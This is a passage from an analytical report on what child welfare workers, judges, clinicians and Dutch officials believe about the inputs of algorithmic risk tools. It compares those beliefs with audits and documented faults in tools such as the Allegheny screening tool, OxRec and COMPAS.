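Workers were largely right about past referrals and the victim's age, and this knowledge could be useful. Some screeners believed that certain families had high scores because parents in custody disputes kept reporting each other. The tool counts referrals but has no information about why they were made, so a screener who knows this and knows the motive has a good reason to discount the score. C7 described a similar reason to discount a high score, which seemed to come from including a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child.

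Workers could know whether an input raised or lowered the score without knowing by how much. The ACLU compared people whose inputs were identical except for whether the alleged perpetrator had any behavioural health history, and found that this history raised the score by 0 to 3 points. The workers had no information of this kind, and Kawakami and colleagues could not say how accurate the workers' beliefs about weight were.

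### Keeping the inputs from staff to prevent gaming

The county deliberately withheld these details from its staff. Kawakami and colleagues report that the tool's designers and administrators feared that workers who knew exactly how the tool worked might enter information to get the score they wanted.

This fear is reasonable for some inputs. Screeners choose the allegation category and have some say over whom to include on a report. One worker who believed that allegations affected the score was already adjusting them without official guidance, and avoided going "super crazy on allegations" so as not to raise the score unfairly.

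The fear that workers will game the tool makes less sense for inputs they do not control. The tool draws most of these automatically from county records, and screeners cannot change a person's jail record even if they know the tool uses it. The county had also published the list of variables online, so any worker who wanted to game the tool could have looked them up. The risk of gaming is a reason to withhold the weights of the few inputs that staff control, but a weak reason to leave staff guessing about the others.

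Secrecy about how the tool worked also had a downside. C7 compared using the score to religious faith, and C3 said that knowing more about how the tool reached a score would make them pay more attention to it. Kawakami and colleagues did not test whether disclosure would have improved decisions, and the workers' hope that it would is not strong evidence.

Beliefs about inputs were only one influence on workers' decisions. Some workers followed high scores against their own judgment because managers reviewed overrides at monthly meetings. One worker, C1, told the researchers that the score had never changed one of their recommendations. The researchers then watched C1 switch from closing a report to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score, although the score was not high enough to trigger the county's mandatory protocol.

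### Douglas County: explaining scores by records the tool did not have

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 of these meetings, which covered 207 reports. The meetings were recorded during a randomised trial in which only some teams could see a score from the Douglas County Decision Aide.

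The Decision Aide predicts the same outcome as the Allegheny tool, on the same scale. It uses 460 predictors drawn from child welfare records and data on eligibility for public benefits. It has no data on parents' contact with the criminal justice system.

Every caseworker attended three hours of training on the tool. The trainers said that scores came from past child welfare referrals and public benefits, and did not reflect the current report. Part of this disclosure about inputs seems to have worked, since caseworkers often pointed out, correctly, that the tool could not consider the contents of the current report.

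The workers nevertheless used parents' criminal history to explain scores. One expected a high score because the parents had been involved with the criminal justice system. Another thought a score was probably low because the family's history contained only one charge of driving under the influence. A third, discussing a child who had been hurt in an altercation with their mother, guessed that the score would have been a 1 without the family's several criminal justice entries.

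The order of work at the meetings may explain the mistake. Before opening the score, a team reviewed the family's history, including child welfare records and the parents' court records. The tool used the child welfare records but not the court records, and the caseworkers had just read both together. According to Eiermann and colleagues, staff learned in training what the tool used but had to work out for themselves that it didn't use court records. The tool's screen showed the score and a chart of removal rates, with no reminder of what the score left out. Some caseworkers also admitted that they had not read the training materials or did not know which records the tool used.

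A caseworker who moved from one county to the other would have to reverse several beliefs about which inputs the risk score uses. Allegheny's tool uses criminal records and, since 2018, the current allegation, while Douglas's used neither. The Douglas tool also relied on benefits data that Allegheny had largely or wholly given up. Caseworkers therefore can't reliably infer one tool's inputs from their general experience with risk scores.

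It is less clear that these beliefs changed anyone's decision. The teams formed a view before they looked at the score. When the score matched their view, they moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question such a score. The caseworkers discussed what the tool might be overweighting or missing only when the score differed from their view. This suggests that many of their claims about inputs were justifications for a decision they had already made. If a belief that the tool overweights alcohol were guiding a team, for instance, the team should sometimes have doubted a high score that it agreed with.

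### What the regression can and cannot show

Eiermann and colleagues expected that caseworkers who explained away unwelcome scores would make decisions unrelated to the scores. To test this, they used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of an investigation changed with each extra point of score, and found no significant association (β = −0.02, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72).

A coefficient of −0.02 means that each extra point multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 0.98, which is almost no change. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.10 to 0.06. Across a ten-point difference in score, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 60 percent in the odds to a rise of about 80 percent.

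Caseworkers who knew every input could also have produced this result. They might put the current allegation first, as their job arguably requires, and the tool did not use it. The caseworkers in the study found mid-range scores "useless" and ignored them. They also closed four reports despite the scores because the families were already in contact with social workers or the parents had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor. Families like these may well have high scores, so such decisions would weaken or even reverse any positive association.

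The regression also does not measure whether seeing a score changed a decision. That requires comparing teams that saw scores with teams that did not. Eiermann and colleagues cite such a comparison from the larger trial, in which caseworkers with access to scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. The researchers also found two decisions in the transcripts that changed after a team saw a high score. One involved possible physical abuse and a score of 16, and the other alleged sexual abuse and a score of 20.

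### How far small samples go

A few interviews can prove that a false belief exists. C7's mistake about allegations refutes the idea that using a tool every day teaches every operator what goes into it. Close observation can also show how people arrive at their beliefs. A survey would probably miss this, and would not have revealed the guessing games unless its designers already knew to ask about them.

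These studies do not establish how common such beliefs were. Kawakami and colleagues did not ask all 13 workers about the same list of inputs. Three workers doubted that allegations mattered much, but others may have shared that doubt without mentioning it. The sample is more informative about this one office, because the county had only 23 call screener positions in April 2019, and the nine screeners in the sample may have been a large share of the staff.

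In Douglas County, the researchers could not track individuals from one meeting to the next, so if criminal history was blamed at five meetings, the remarks could have come from five caseworkers or from one. The caseworkers also knew they were being recorded, and the recordings date from soon after the tool's introduction, when confusion was most likely. But the transcripts show what caseworkers said to each other when they had a real decision to make, whereas an interviewer who asks what goes into a score may prompt a person to invent a theory on the spot.

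Neither study measured whether the workers' beliefs made their decisions worse. A fault in the Allegheny tool provides some evidence, because it let researchers see what poorly informed screeners did when the scores were wrong.

### The Allegheny glitch

From its early days until February 2019, the tool received some wrong inputs because of a technical fault that the screeners did not know about. Counts and yes-or-no facts often came out as zero for families who did have the relevant records. Judging by the county's 2019 account, this was probably because the code for some variables searched the tables that hold data after staff finalise a case, while at the time of the call the data was still in temporary tables. Most of the resulting scores were close to the right ones, but the wrong ones tended to be too low.

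In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score on the screen with the score the tool should have shown, recalculated later from corrected inputs. They used decisions up to December 2017 and left out reports that the law required the county to investigate.

The screeners' decisions followed the correct score more closely than the one they saw. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent for investigation almost 60 percent of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with around 30 percent of the others. Investigations later supported these choices. Investigators, who never see the score, accepted more than half of the families in the first group for services, compared with 15 percent of the rest. Reports that should have carried the "mandatory" flag went to investigation at about the same rate whatever the displayed score, even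 when it was more than 12 points too low.

Workers did worse with scores that were too high. They investigated 57 percent of the reports that the tool mistakenly flagged for mandatory investigation, compared with 66 percent of all the reports it flagged. Overriding a flag required a supervisor's approval.

Cheng and Chouldechova found the same imbalance in 14,475 reports from December 2016 to July 2018. They held constant the displayed score and many features of the report, such as the types of allegation and the ages of the people involved. A score that was too low raised the chance of an investigation by about 12 percentage points, while one that was too high lowered it by about 4. Screeners may find it easier to notice that a score is too low, or they may care more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family needlessly.

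These workers compensated for many bad scores without knowing much about the tool's inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers could do this because they still had the original records. When the tool counted a family's past referrals as zero, the screener could open the county's database and read them. Many screeners had also learned to interpret these records before the tool existed. Consistent with this, the screeners Kawakami and colleagues observed drew on several sources of information before making a recommendation.

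Screeners may have appeared to correct wrong scores without noticing that those particular scores were wrong. Someone who ignored the score and relied on the records would appear to correct it, because the correct score summarises those same records. The screeners did not ignore the tool altogether. They investigated 58 percent of the reports that deserved the mandatory flag before the launch and 71 percent afterwards. But giving the score little weight could explain most of the apparent correction, and doing so would be a fault in an office where the scores were accurate.

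The glitch was also an easy test for operators who did not know the score's inputs, because they only had to read the correct information in front of them. Knowing the inputs matters more when an operator has to decide whether the score already includes a fact, such as the allegation category. The glitch studies did not examine such decisions.

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether screeners who had never worked without the tool would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by dividing 76 screeners into 11 seniors who had handled many reports both before and after the launch, 16 juniors who had started after it, and 49 temporary workers. Among reports without a mandatory flag, a score that was too low raised the chance of an investigation by 14 percentage points for seniors and temporary workers and by 15 for juniors. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

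Juniors followed the displayed score slightly more closely than seniors. Each extra point raised the chance of an investigation by 1.1 percentage points for juniors and 0.8 for seniors. Seniors also investigated more reports at any given score. Supervisors may have given seniors the harder cases, and the researchers had no reliable measure of maltreatment, so they couldn't judge whose decisions were better. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that only people trained before the tool was introduced could compensate for its errors. Juniors might have learned from the seniors around them how to read the records, in which case the skill could fade as the seniors leave.

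### The county's account of what staff understood

The county's early evidence was much more encouraging than the interviews. In a February 2017 survey of call screeners, 89 percent reportedly understood what was in the data sources behind the score, and 94 percent understood what the score predicted. The percentages are consistent with about 18 respondents, so 89 percent would be 16 people.

The survey and the interviews could both be accurate. The survey came before the second version changed the inputs, and at least some of the screeners whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had joined after the survey. But if the survey asked screeners whether they understood, which seems likely, it measured their confidence more than their knowledge. C7, for example, would presumably have claimed to know whether allegations counted.

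In the same survey, more than 60 percent of respondents said they rarely or never searched the records further when the score was high. Some said this was because they had already searched them, and others because the score was already based on the same data. The second would normally be a good reason not to search further, but in February 2017 the glitch was turning some of that data into zeros.

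By April 2024 the county had changed its position. In a review of research on the tool, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, which runs it, acknowledged that staff had "little understanding" of how the tool calculates scores, despite their training. This acknowledgment rests on the interviews by Kawakami and colleagues, so it adds no independent evidence. The department planned a training module for new staff on the science behind the tool, and individual feedback for screeners on overrides that helped or hurt. In its plan, the department did not mention telling staff which inputs the tool uses or how much each one counts.

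## Surveys and interviews in courts, hospitals, lending and hiring

Researchers found the mistakes of child welfare workers by comparing what the workers said with the tool's documentation. Few studies of other operators include that comparison. The researchers mostly asked whether people liked, trusted or used a tool, and learned only in passing what people thought its inputs were. The most useful of these studies concern judges, who often work with risk scores that have short, public lists of inputs.

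A survey that reports only how many judges "understand" a tool does not distinguish judges who don't know which inputs it uses from judges who are wrong about them. A judge who admits to not knowing can look up the inputs or disregard the score, but one who is wrongly sure that the score already reflects the defendant's employment has no reason to check, and will not adjust for employment when setting bail.

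### Virginia's five-item form

Virginia uses short scoring forms to identify people convicted of drug and property crimes who could serve an alternative to prison. *Assessing Risk* (2019), an article by members of a team that studied the forms, lists the five inputs for larceny: the offender's age, gender, prior adult felony convictions, prior adult incarcerations, and whether the offender was under legal restraint, such as probation, at the time. A score below a cutoff leads to a recommendation for an alternative sentence. The state publishes the forms, so any judge can look up the inputs.

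For *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing*, Monahan and colleagues (2018) surveyed Virginia's circuit judges by post, and 85 (53 percent) replied. Of these, 29 percent called themselves "very familiar" with the risk assessment tool used in sentencing, while 22 percent were "unfamiliar" or "slightly familiar." Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) cites these figures as evidence that many judges don't really know what goes into the scores.

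The figures are judges' ratings of their own familiarity, so they do not show that. A judge who handles the form every week may still have forgotten that gender is on it, and one who modestly answers "slightly familiar" may be able to name all five items. Because the ratings could be wrong in either direction, the 22 percent is not even a minimum.

The larceny form is short enough that researchers could easily write a direct test of which inputs judges think it uses. They could give judges a checklist of the five real inputs and five plausible ones that the form lacks, such as employment, education, drug use, juvenile record and the value of the stolen goods. Judges would mark each item "used", "not used" or "don't know". Four imaginary judges might answer as follows.

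| Judge | Real inputs marked "used" | Absent inputs marked "used" | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the form | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Marks everything as used | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Admits not knowing | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Answers from a personal theory of crime | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

If the researchers counted only the real inputs that each judge recognised, the judge who marks everything would look as well informed as the one who knows the form. If they didn't offer "don't know" as an answer, the judge who admits ignorance would have to guess, and the wrong guesses, about half the items, would look like five false beliefs.

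Even the full checklist leaves some doubt about whether a judge who marks every item already believed that the form counts employment or first thought of it while reading the list. Asking an open question first would help to distinguish the two.

The Virginia team also interviewed some of the judges. *Risk and Resources* (Metz, Monahan and colleagues, 2019) reports that some judges knew the tool and embraced its benefits, while others knew nothing about its function or empirical basis. The interviews are better evidence of ignorance than the survey ratings, because an interviewer can ask a follow-up question, but they are not evidence of false beliefs about the inputs. One judge admitted paying very little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." A judge like that may have no opinion about which factors the worksheets count.

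Judges' frequent rejection of the form's advice also does not necessarily mean that they misunderstood it. Only 42 percent of offenders whom the form rated low risk received an alternative sentence, and the rate for individual judges ranged from 7 to 85 percent. Judges said they often had no treatment programme to send people to. The team tested this explanation and found that judges' likelihood of choosing an alternative without jail rose from 44 percent in areas with the fewest treatment resources to 71 percent in those with the most. The form does not consider whether local treatment is available, so a judge who overrode it for this reason may have understood it perfectly.

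### Pennsylvania's checked misconceptions

*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) compares what judges said about their tool with the facts about it. Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which the state introduced in July 2020, adds up points for factors including age, gender, number of prior convictions, type of current offence and any prior juvenile adjudication. For example, a defendant under 21 gets 5 points for age, and one over 49 gets none. The total runs from 0 to 18, but judges do not see it. If the total is low or high, the sentencing form displays "Additional Information", a suggestion that the judge get more information about the defendant, typically by ordering a background report. Otherwise the form displays "NA".

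Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, and 13 revealed some misconception about the tool. The misconceptions that Pruss describes are mainly about things other than the tool's inputs, so 13 out of 15 is not the rate of false belief about inputs. Judges thought that the tool showed them a risk score, that it covered drunk-driving cases, or that they had to do something to make it run. One could not believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

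One of the judges' claims relates more closely to the inputs. A judge who generally favoured risk assessment said the tool was biased in favour of sex offenders, which Pruss reports is untrue. The type of offence is an input, so this judge may have been wrong about its weight or direction. The belief that the tool displays a score may also be out of date, because an earlier version displayed one and the state's sentencing commission removed it after years of public criticism. Pruss does not say whether any of the mistaken judges had followed those debates.

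The label can also mislead judges. One judge remarked that people who see "Additional Information" from a risk tool may worry about how dangerous the defendant is. The same label appears for defendants with the lowest scores, so a judge who reads it as a warning will think the tool rated those defendants high-risk when it rated them low-risk.

Ignorance of the tool may be more common among Pennsylvania's judges than the interviews suggest. Pruss approached 86 judges, and some declined because they knew too little about it. Several who took part were ashamed to have their lack of awareness on record, and embarrassment gives an expert a motive to make up an answer rather than admit to not having one.

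These misconceptions probably did little harm, because only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall it ever affecting a decision to order a report. Most of the others said it was useless to them because they had settled habits about when to order reports.

### What pretrial judges know about omissions

Judges in pretrial hearings, who decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home, seem to know more about their tools' limits. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large US criminal courts. Each court had its own tool for predicting missed court dates and new arrests. All four tools used age, current and pending charges, and prior record. Three also used education or employment and drug or alcohol use, two used home and family life, and one used the defendant's attitudes.

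One judge, whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia, complained that the scores ignored weapons, victims and juvenile records, and Esthappan confirms that they do. Garcia was especially worried about guns with extended magazines, and several months later Esthappan watched her handle a case involving one. When the public defender cited the defendant's low score, Garcia interrupted and ordered detention, citing the weapon and saying that the nature of the charge outweighed the score.

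The weapon was private information, so Garcia had a good reason to adjust for it. Her adjustment for the charge is harder to assess because the tool also used current charges. If it already gave the defendant points for facing a violent felony, Garcia counted part of the charge twice, much as an Allegheny screener does by adjusting for a category of allegation that the score includes. If it only recorded whether other charges were pending, she did not. Esthappan's list of inputs is too general to show which was the case. The question matters for other judges too, since most of those interviewed thought it acceptable to depart from a score that did not match their view of a serious charge.

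In the Midwest court, the case file could also mislead judges about the tool's inputs. The tool used none of the social items, such as employment, but pretrial officers collected these details in interviews and added them to the file. A judge could easily attribute a score to something the tool never received, as the Douglas County caseworkers did. Esthappan asked the judges what they thought of the scores and how they used them, but their answers would not reliably reveal this mistake.

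For *The Intuitive-Override Model*, DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues (2021) interviewed judges in three cities that use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). This pretrial tool has nine inputs: the person's age and eight facts about their charges, convictions and past failures to appear in court. The judges often discussed what it lacks. Several said that in domestic violence cases they wanted the history of such violence, police reports and victims' statements, none of which the tool includes. One correctly recalled that the court used to consider community ties and employment but no longer did.

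The same judges knew that the PSA does not include race or ethnicity, but they disagreed about how it would affect racial disparities. Most said that because it leaves these out, it would reduce disparities or leave them unchanged. One judge disagreed, pointing out that police stop and arrest men of color more often, so they are more likely to have the prior convictions that raise a score. Both sides would correctly identify the PSA's inputs if asked, yet they disagree about its effect on disparities, which are one of the main things oversight is supposed to catch.

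Interviews like these may make judges look better informed than they are. Judges explain an override by naming something the score misses, so the interviews reveal what they think it omits. A judge who wrongly thinks the score already covers weapons has no override to explain. Asking people why they depart from a score can therefore uncover double counting, but it will usually miss operators who neglect private information because they believe the tool already has it.

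### How a judge can misunderstand the tool, or the question

Watching judges work can reveal mistakes that they would not think to mention. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, asked eight judges from districts that use the PSA to think aloud while deciding hypothetical cases with it. One judge, P8, objected to a defendant's "new criminal activity" score of 2 because the man had only one charge.

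P8 seems to have thought that this score counts the charges in the current case. It actually predicts, on a scale from 1 to 6, whether the defendant will be arrested on a new charge if released. DeMichele and colleagues list its inputs as the person's age, whether another charge was pending at the time of arrest, various prior convictions, any past sentence to incarceration and recent failures to appear. If this reading is right, the score's name misled a regular user about both what it predicts and what goes into it. Yacoby and colleagues quote the remark as an example of doubt about the tool's accuracy, so they may have recorded a false belief as an opinion.

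The same experiment exposed a problem with asking hypothetical questions. After each decision, the researchers showed the judge how one change to the defendant's record would alter the tool's recommendation. This was meant to explain the tool, but the judges at first thought the defendant's record had really changed. When a change involved a pending charge, some asked what the charge was. That would be a sensible question when deciding the case, but the PSA's inputs treat every pending charge alike.

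The first four judges made this mistake despite a tutorial and comprehension questions. The researchers gave the other four a live presentation, after which nearly all of them could explain the hypothetical changes well, but the confusion persisted. If a researcher asks, "What if he had missed one fewer court date?", a judge may therefore describe their own decision, and the researcher may mistake it for the judge's belief about the tool. Asking separately what the tool would recommend and what the judge would decide should reduce this risk.

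Some remarks remain ambiguous without a follow-up question, even when the judge has understood the original one. A judge in Esthappan's interviews, called Miller, defended following the score in cases suitable for release without bail: "There's a vast amount of data involved in that recommendation." This is true if Miller meant the many past cases that developers used to build such tools. But Miller may have meant that the tool takes in a vast amount about each defendant, which is false, because none of the four tools used more than seven broad kinds of input. That belief would be the more dangerous of the two, since a judge who held it might think nothing important was missing.

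Agreement with a score is no better as a measure of understanding. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 63 percent of judges always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores. A judge can agree with a score because both rely on the defendant's record, or because the judge wrongly thinks the tool uses everything in the file.

### What clinicians say about AI in general

What clinicians say in interviews can be harder to check, because a doctor may talk about "AI" without naming a tool. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector about why professionals adopt or avoid AI tools. They conclude that "faulty beliefs" about what models can do shape these choices.

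The evidence for that conclusion is thin, consisting of general remarks by two participants. P05, who works in law, said that people credit AI with a neutrality and objectivity it does not deserve. P08, who works in medicine, said that so many different people now create models that clinicians without a background in modern machine learning struggle to "judge what's a really good model". These remarks may both be fair, but they describe other people's beliefs, and they are about bias and quality, not inputs. Yu and colleagues do not compare those beliefs with how any particular tool works.

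The sample also limits what the interviews can show about ordinary clinicians. The researchers contacted 24 people in medicine, and six took part. They looked for candidates partly among people who had published articles about AI in their field, and they accepted both practitioners and researchers who had worked closely with practitioners. All six described their familiarity with AI as intermediate or better.

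In these interviews, participants from several fields also said that professional experience gives them context that models do not capture. Whether this is true depends on the model. The X-ray classifier in the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues used only the image, so a doctor who knew the patient's history had information that the classifier lacked. A model that reads the whole medical record may already have used that history, and a doctor who believes that AI always lacks context may then count it twice.

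The radiology experiment remains the better evidence about clinicians, because Agarwal and colleagues told the participants what the AI used and tested their comprehension. But it measured what radiologists knew shortly after being told, so it cannot show what doctors believe about a tool that their hospital introduced two years ago, with training they may have missed.

### Loan officers, recruiters and tools without a fixed list

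None of these interview studies included loan officers, underwriters or recruiters, so they provide no estimate of how often such operators are mistaken. The results for judges do not carry over easily to these groups, because judges get a public form with a handful of items, whereas a lender or recruiter may use a commercial product whose maker keeps the inputs secret. Researchers could then record what operators believe but could not check whether those beliefs are correct.

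Surveys of consumers would be a poor substitute for surveys of operators. A consumer survey about credit scores shows what borrowers think goes into them, but borrowers don't see thousands of scores or decide whether to override one. Borrowers' mistakes may affect how they manage their own debts, while a loan officer who is wrong about whether a score includes income or existing debts may reject someone who can afford a loan or approve someone who can't.

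Recruiters who screen applicants with a language model are harder to survey, because there may be no fixed list of inputs to ask about. The model could use hobbies for one applicant but not for another. Researchers would have to ask recruiters about particular applicants, then alter those applicants' documents and rerun the model to see what changed.

Researchers would also need to ask separately what the model can infer and what it uses. A recruiter might say that the model ignores ethnicity because the company removes names from résumés. Experiments by Tan and colleagues and by Chen and Xiao contradict that reasoning, but the recruiter could still be right that the model doesn't use ethnicity to make its choices.

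Judges are starting to face the same difficulty. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of US federal judges. More than 60 percent of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). A judge can find out what Virginia's larceny form counts by reading its five items, but one who asks a language model to summarise a case file would have to check which documents it received, and even then would not know which of them had affected the summary.

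## Audits and inquiries that compared claimed inputs with real ones

Interviewers often learn what operators believe about a system but can't check whether those beliefs are true. Auditors and regulators can demand source code, training records and internal letters to find out which inputs a system really uses, but they rarely ask its operators what they thought it used. The evidence of belief that auditors and regulators have is mostly what organisations claimed in letters, manuals and press statements. Such claims are weaker evidence than a remark an operator makes while working, because the person who wrote them may have known they were false.

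### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefit model

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. From 2013, its benefits department used a model to choose which applications staff should check by hand. The model compared each application with past correct and incorrect ones on a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. It then gave the application a risk score from 0 to 1.

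In April 2017 an informant told the Dutch data protection authority that the department was recording the second nationalities of Dutch applicants, and was probably checking foreign applicants more often. The tax authority replied in July that it had no data on second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the department's director corrected this reply, saying that the first statement was wrong and the second was not entirely complete.

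The data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) published its findings in July 2020 in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Its investigators obtained eight of the model's scorecards, which list the indicators and the points for each. From at least March 2016 until October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The director said that not being Dutch raised the risk score, though not enough to produce a high score by itself. The model was therefore using nationality when the tax authority denied it. The denial could reflect ignorance or concealment, so it doesn't prove that anyone at the tax authority held a false belief. It did leave the regulator misinformed for 21 months.

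Second nationality was never an indicator in the model, which treated a Dutch person with a second passport simply as Dutch. The department was therefore telling the truth when it told the national ombudsman that a second nationality was no reason for selection. But nationality did play a part, and denying one input can mislead people about a similar one. A full list of indicators would have avoided this.

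The staff who checked the selected applications did not know why the model had chosen them. They could see an applicant's nationality, because entitlement depends partly on whether a foreign applicant lives in the country lawfully. A case handler who treated foreign nationality as a further reason for suspicion would have counted it twice, because the model had already used it. Whether any handler did so is unknown, since their beliefs are not on record. The model had no indicator for lawful residence, so a handler could not assume that a foreign applicant's high score meant a problem with the applicant's residence status.

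Being selected could delay a family's payments and lead to demands for more evidence. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), parents, journalists, politicians and oversight bodies could not get meaningful information about how the model worked, or even about its existence. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, judged the indicator discriminatory and, in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawful processing by the benefits department. The scandal involved tens of thousands of false accusations, and the indicator can't account for all the harm, because the department had also looked up nationalities when investigating organised fraud.

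The department removed the indicator in October 2018 because, after retraining, it no longer helped to predict incorrect applications. The model was retrained regularly, and each time some indicators were added and others removed. A list that was correct in 2017 was therefore out of date a year later, although no law or policy had changed.

### A probation tool with two missing questions

Probation officers in the Netherlands advise prosecutors and courts about suspects and offenders. Since 2018 they have used OxRec, a tool developed at Oxford University from data on Swedish prisoners. An officer enters thirteen facts, including the person's age, sex, income, drug use and neighbourhood score. OxRec then estimates the probability of reoffending within one and two years and labels the risk low, medium or high.

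In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The probation service replied that the questions were not based on ethnic variables and that the Dutch version did not ask about ethnicity. The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) checked the software in 2025 and reported its findings in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*.

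The original Swedish tool asked whether the person had a migration background and added a weight only if they did. The Dutch version dropped the question but adds 30.75 percent of that weight for everyone, because 30.75 percent of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background.

The service's reply was therefore correct in a narrow sense. Migration background is not a used input, because changing it would not change this part of the calculation. But van Dijck had objected to the use of a proxy, which the reply didn't address. The Netherlands' human rights institute classes both neighbourhood score and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. The service maintained that the neighbourhood score shifts the probability by only 0 to 2 percent on average. If so, the score does little harm but also does little to improve the predictions, which makes it harder to justify. The inspectorate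 found that nobody had tested how well OxRec works without the two proxies. In its answers to parliamentary questions, the government promises research into possibly discriminatory elements of the tool (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

The second missing question was about severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Swedish model raised the risk score for it, but the Dutch validation data did not record it, so the Dutch version assumes that nobody has such an illness. An officer who knows that someone has psychosis may therefore need to adjust the estimate upwards. OxRec does ask about psychological problems in general, and an officer could easily assume that this question covers psychosis. The inspectorate did not report whether officers assumed this, but it found that the service had not taught them enough to judge when the tool was less reliable, and that the software did not show them the weights.

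The software also had faults that nobody had noticed since 2018, so, as with the Allegheny glitch, someone could have read all the documentation and still been wrong about what it did. Its programmers had swapped the formulas for people who had been in detention and people who had not, which lowered the estimates for the first group and raised them for the second. They had also entered a weight of 0.512 for drug problems instead of 0.571. Finally, the software classed anyone detained for less than six months as never detained. Because of the swap, these people got the correct formula, the one for detainees, so the two faults cancelled out for them.

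To estimate the effect of all these problems, the inspectorate ran the correct and incorrect versions on all roughly 2.9 million possible combinations of answers. The risk category for general reoffending was wrong for about 21 percent of the combinations, usually because it was too low. For violent reoffending, it was wrong for about 6 percent. The simulation counts rare combinations as heavily as common ones, so the share of real people in the wrong category could be well above or below 21 percent. It therefore can't support the statement in the inspectorate's press announcement, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), that the error affected "approximately a quarter of the recommendations".

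It is also unclear how much the errors affected the officers' advice. In 2023 and 2024 officers used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year, and their own conclusion matched its category in 78 percent of cases. As with judges and pretrial scores, this agreement does not show that the officers followed the tool. But the inspectorate interviewed five officers and heard that they gave OxRec as much weight as their own estimate and sometimes let it decide doubtful cases.

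A training podcast encouraged this by comparing an officer's own judgment to a coin toss. It also suggested that an officer who thinks the risk is medium when OxRec rates it low could check whether the percentage is only one or two points from the medium category, and adjust their judgment accordingly. Those differences are much smaller than the tool's simulated errors for general reoffending, where underestimates were off by an average of 4.9 percentage points and overestimates by 6.2.

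The service has since paused OxRec. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security wants it back in use once the service has made all the improvements.

### Did COMPAS use 137 inputs, or six?

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In January 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that a model with only two inputs, age and number of prior convictions, could predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. Their university, Dartmouth, contrasted those two inputs with the "over one hundred pieces of information" that COMPAS supposedly used (137 in the research paper) in its announcement, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

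Equivant, the company that makes COMPAS, wrote in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the number was highly misleading because most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and are "NOT used as predictors". The Verge quoted the company as saying that the risk assessment had "six inputs only".

According to Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, the documentation for COMPAS shows that it collects 137 items through a questionnaire and groups some of them into subscales, such as "History of Violence" or "Substance Abuse". It then adds up the weighted subscales, the defendant's current age and their age at first arrest. The paper lists how many items go into each subscale, so the inputs can be counted in three ways.

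| What counts as an input | General reoffending score | Violent reoffending score |
|---|---|---|
| Every item collected | 137 | 137 |
| Items in the relevant subscales, plus the two ages | 28 | 28 |
| Terms in the final sum | 5 | 5 |

The company was right that the score does not use most of the questionnaire. But "six inputs" is also misleading, because one answer about work can change the vocational subscale and therefore the score. The score probably uses about 28 inputs. None of the three counts gives exactly six, and the company has not published enough for outsiders to explain the difference. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, the journal version of Rudin and colleagues' article, changed the wording to "up to 137 variables".

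The dispute shows only what researchers and journalists believed. A judge who had read that COMPAS uses 137 items could easily assume that the score reflects every answer on the questionnaire, and so fail to adjust for answers it ignores, but no judge in these sources describes making that mistake.

Rudin and colleagues also questioned the company's documentation, which says that each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. To test this, they looked at people with no known criminal history whose current age was also their age at first arrest. These people should have the lowest possible score for their age, because nothing else raises it. If the documentation were correct, their scores would fall in a straight line as age increased.

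The unscaled general score fell with age along a curve rather than a straight line. It dropped by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year between 33 and 50, and 0.021 a year after that. Ageing ten years therefore lowers the score by about 0.56 from age 20 but only about 0.21 from age 60.

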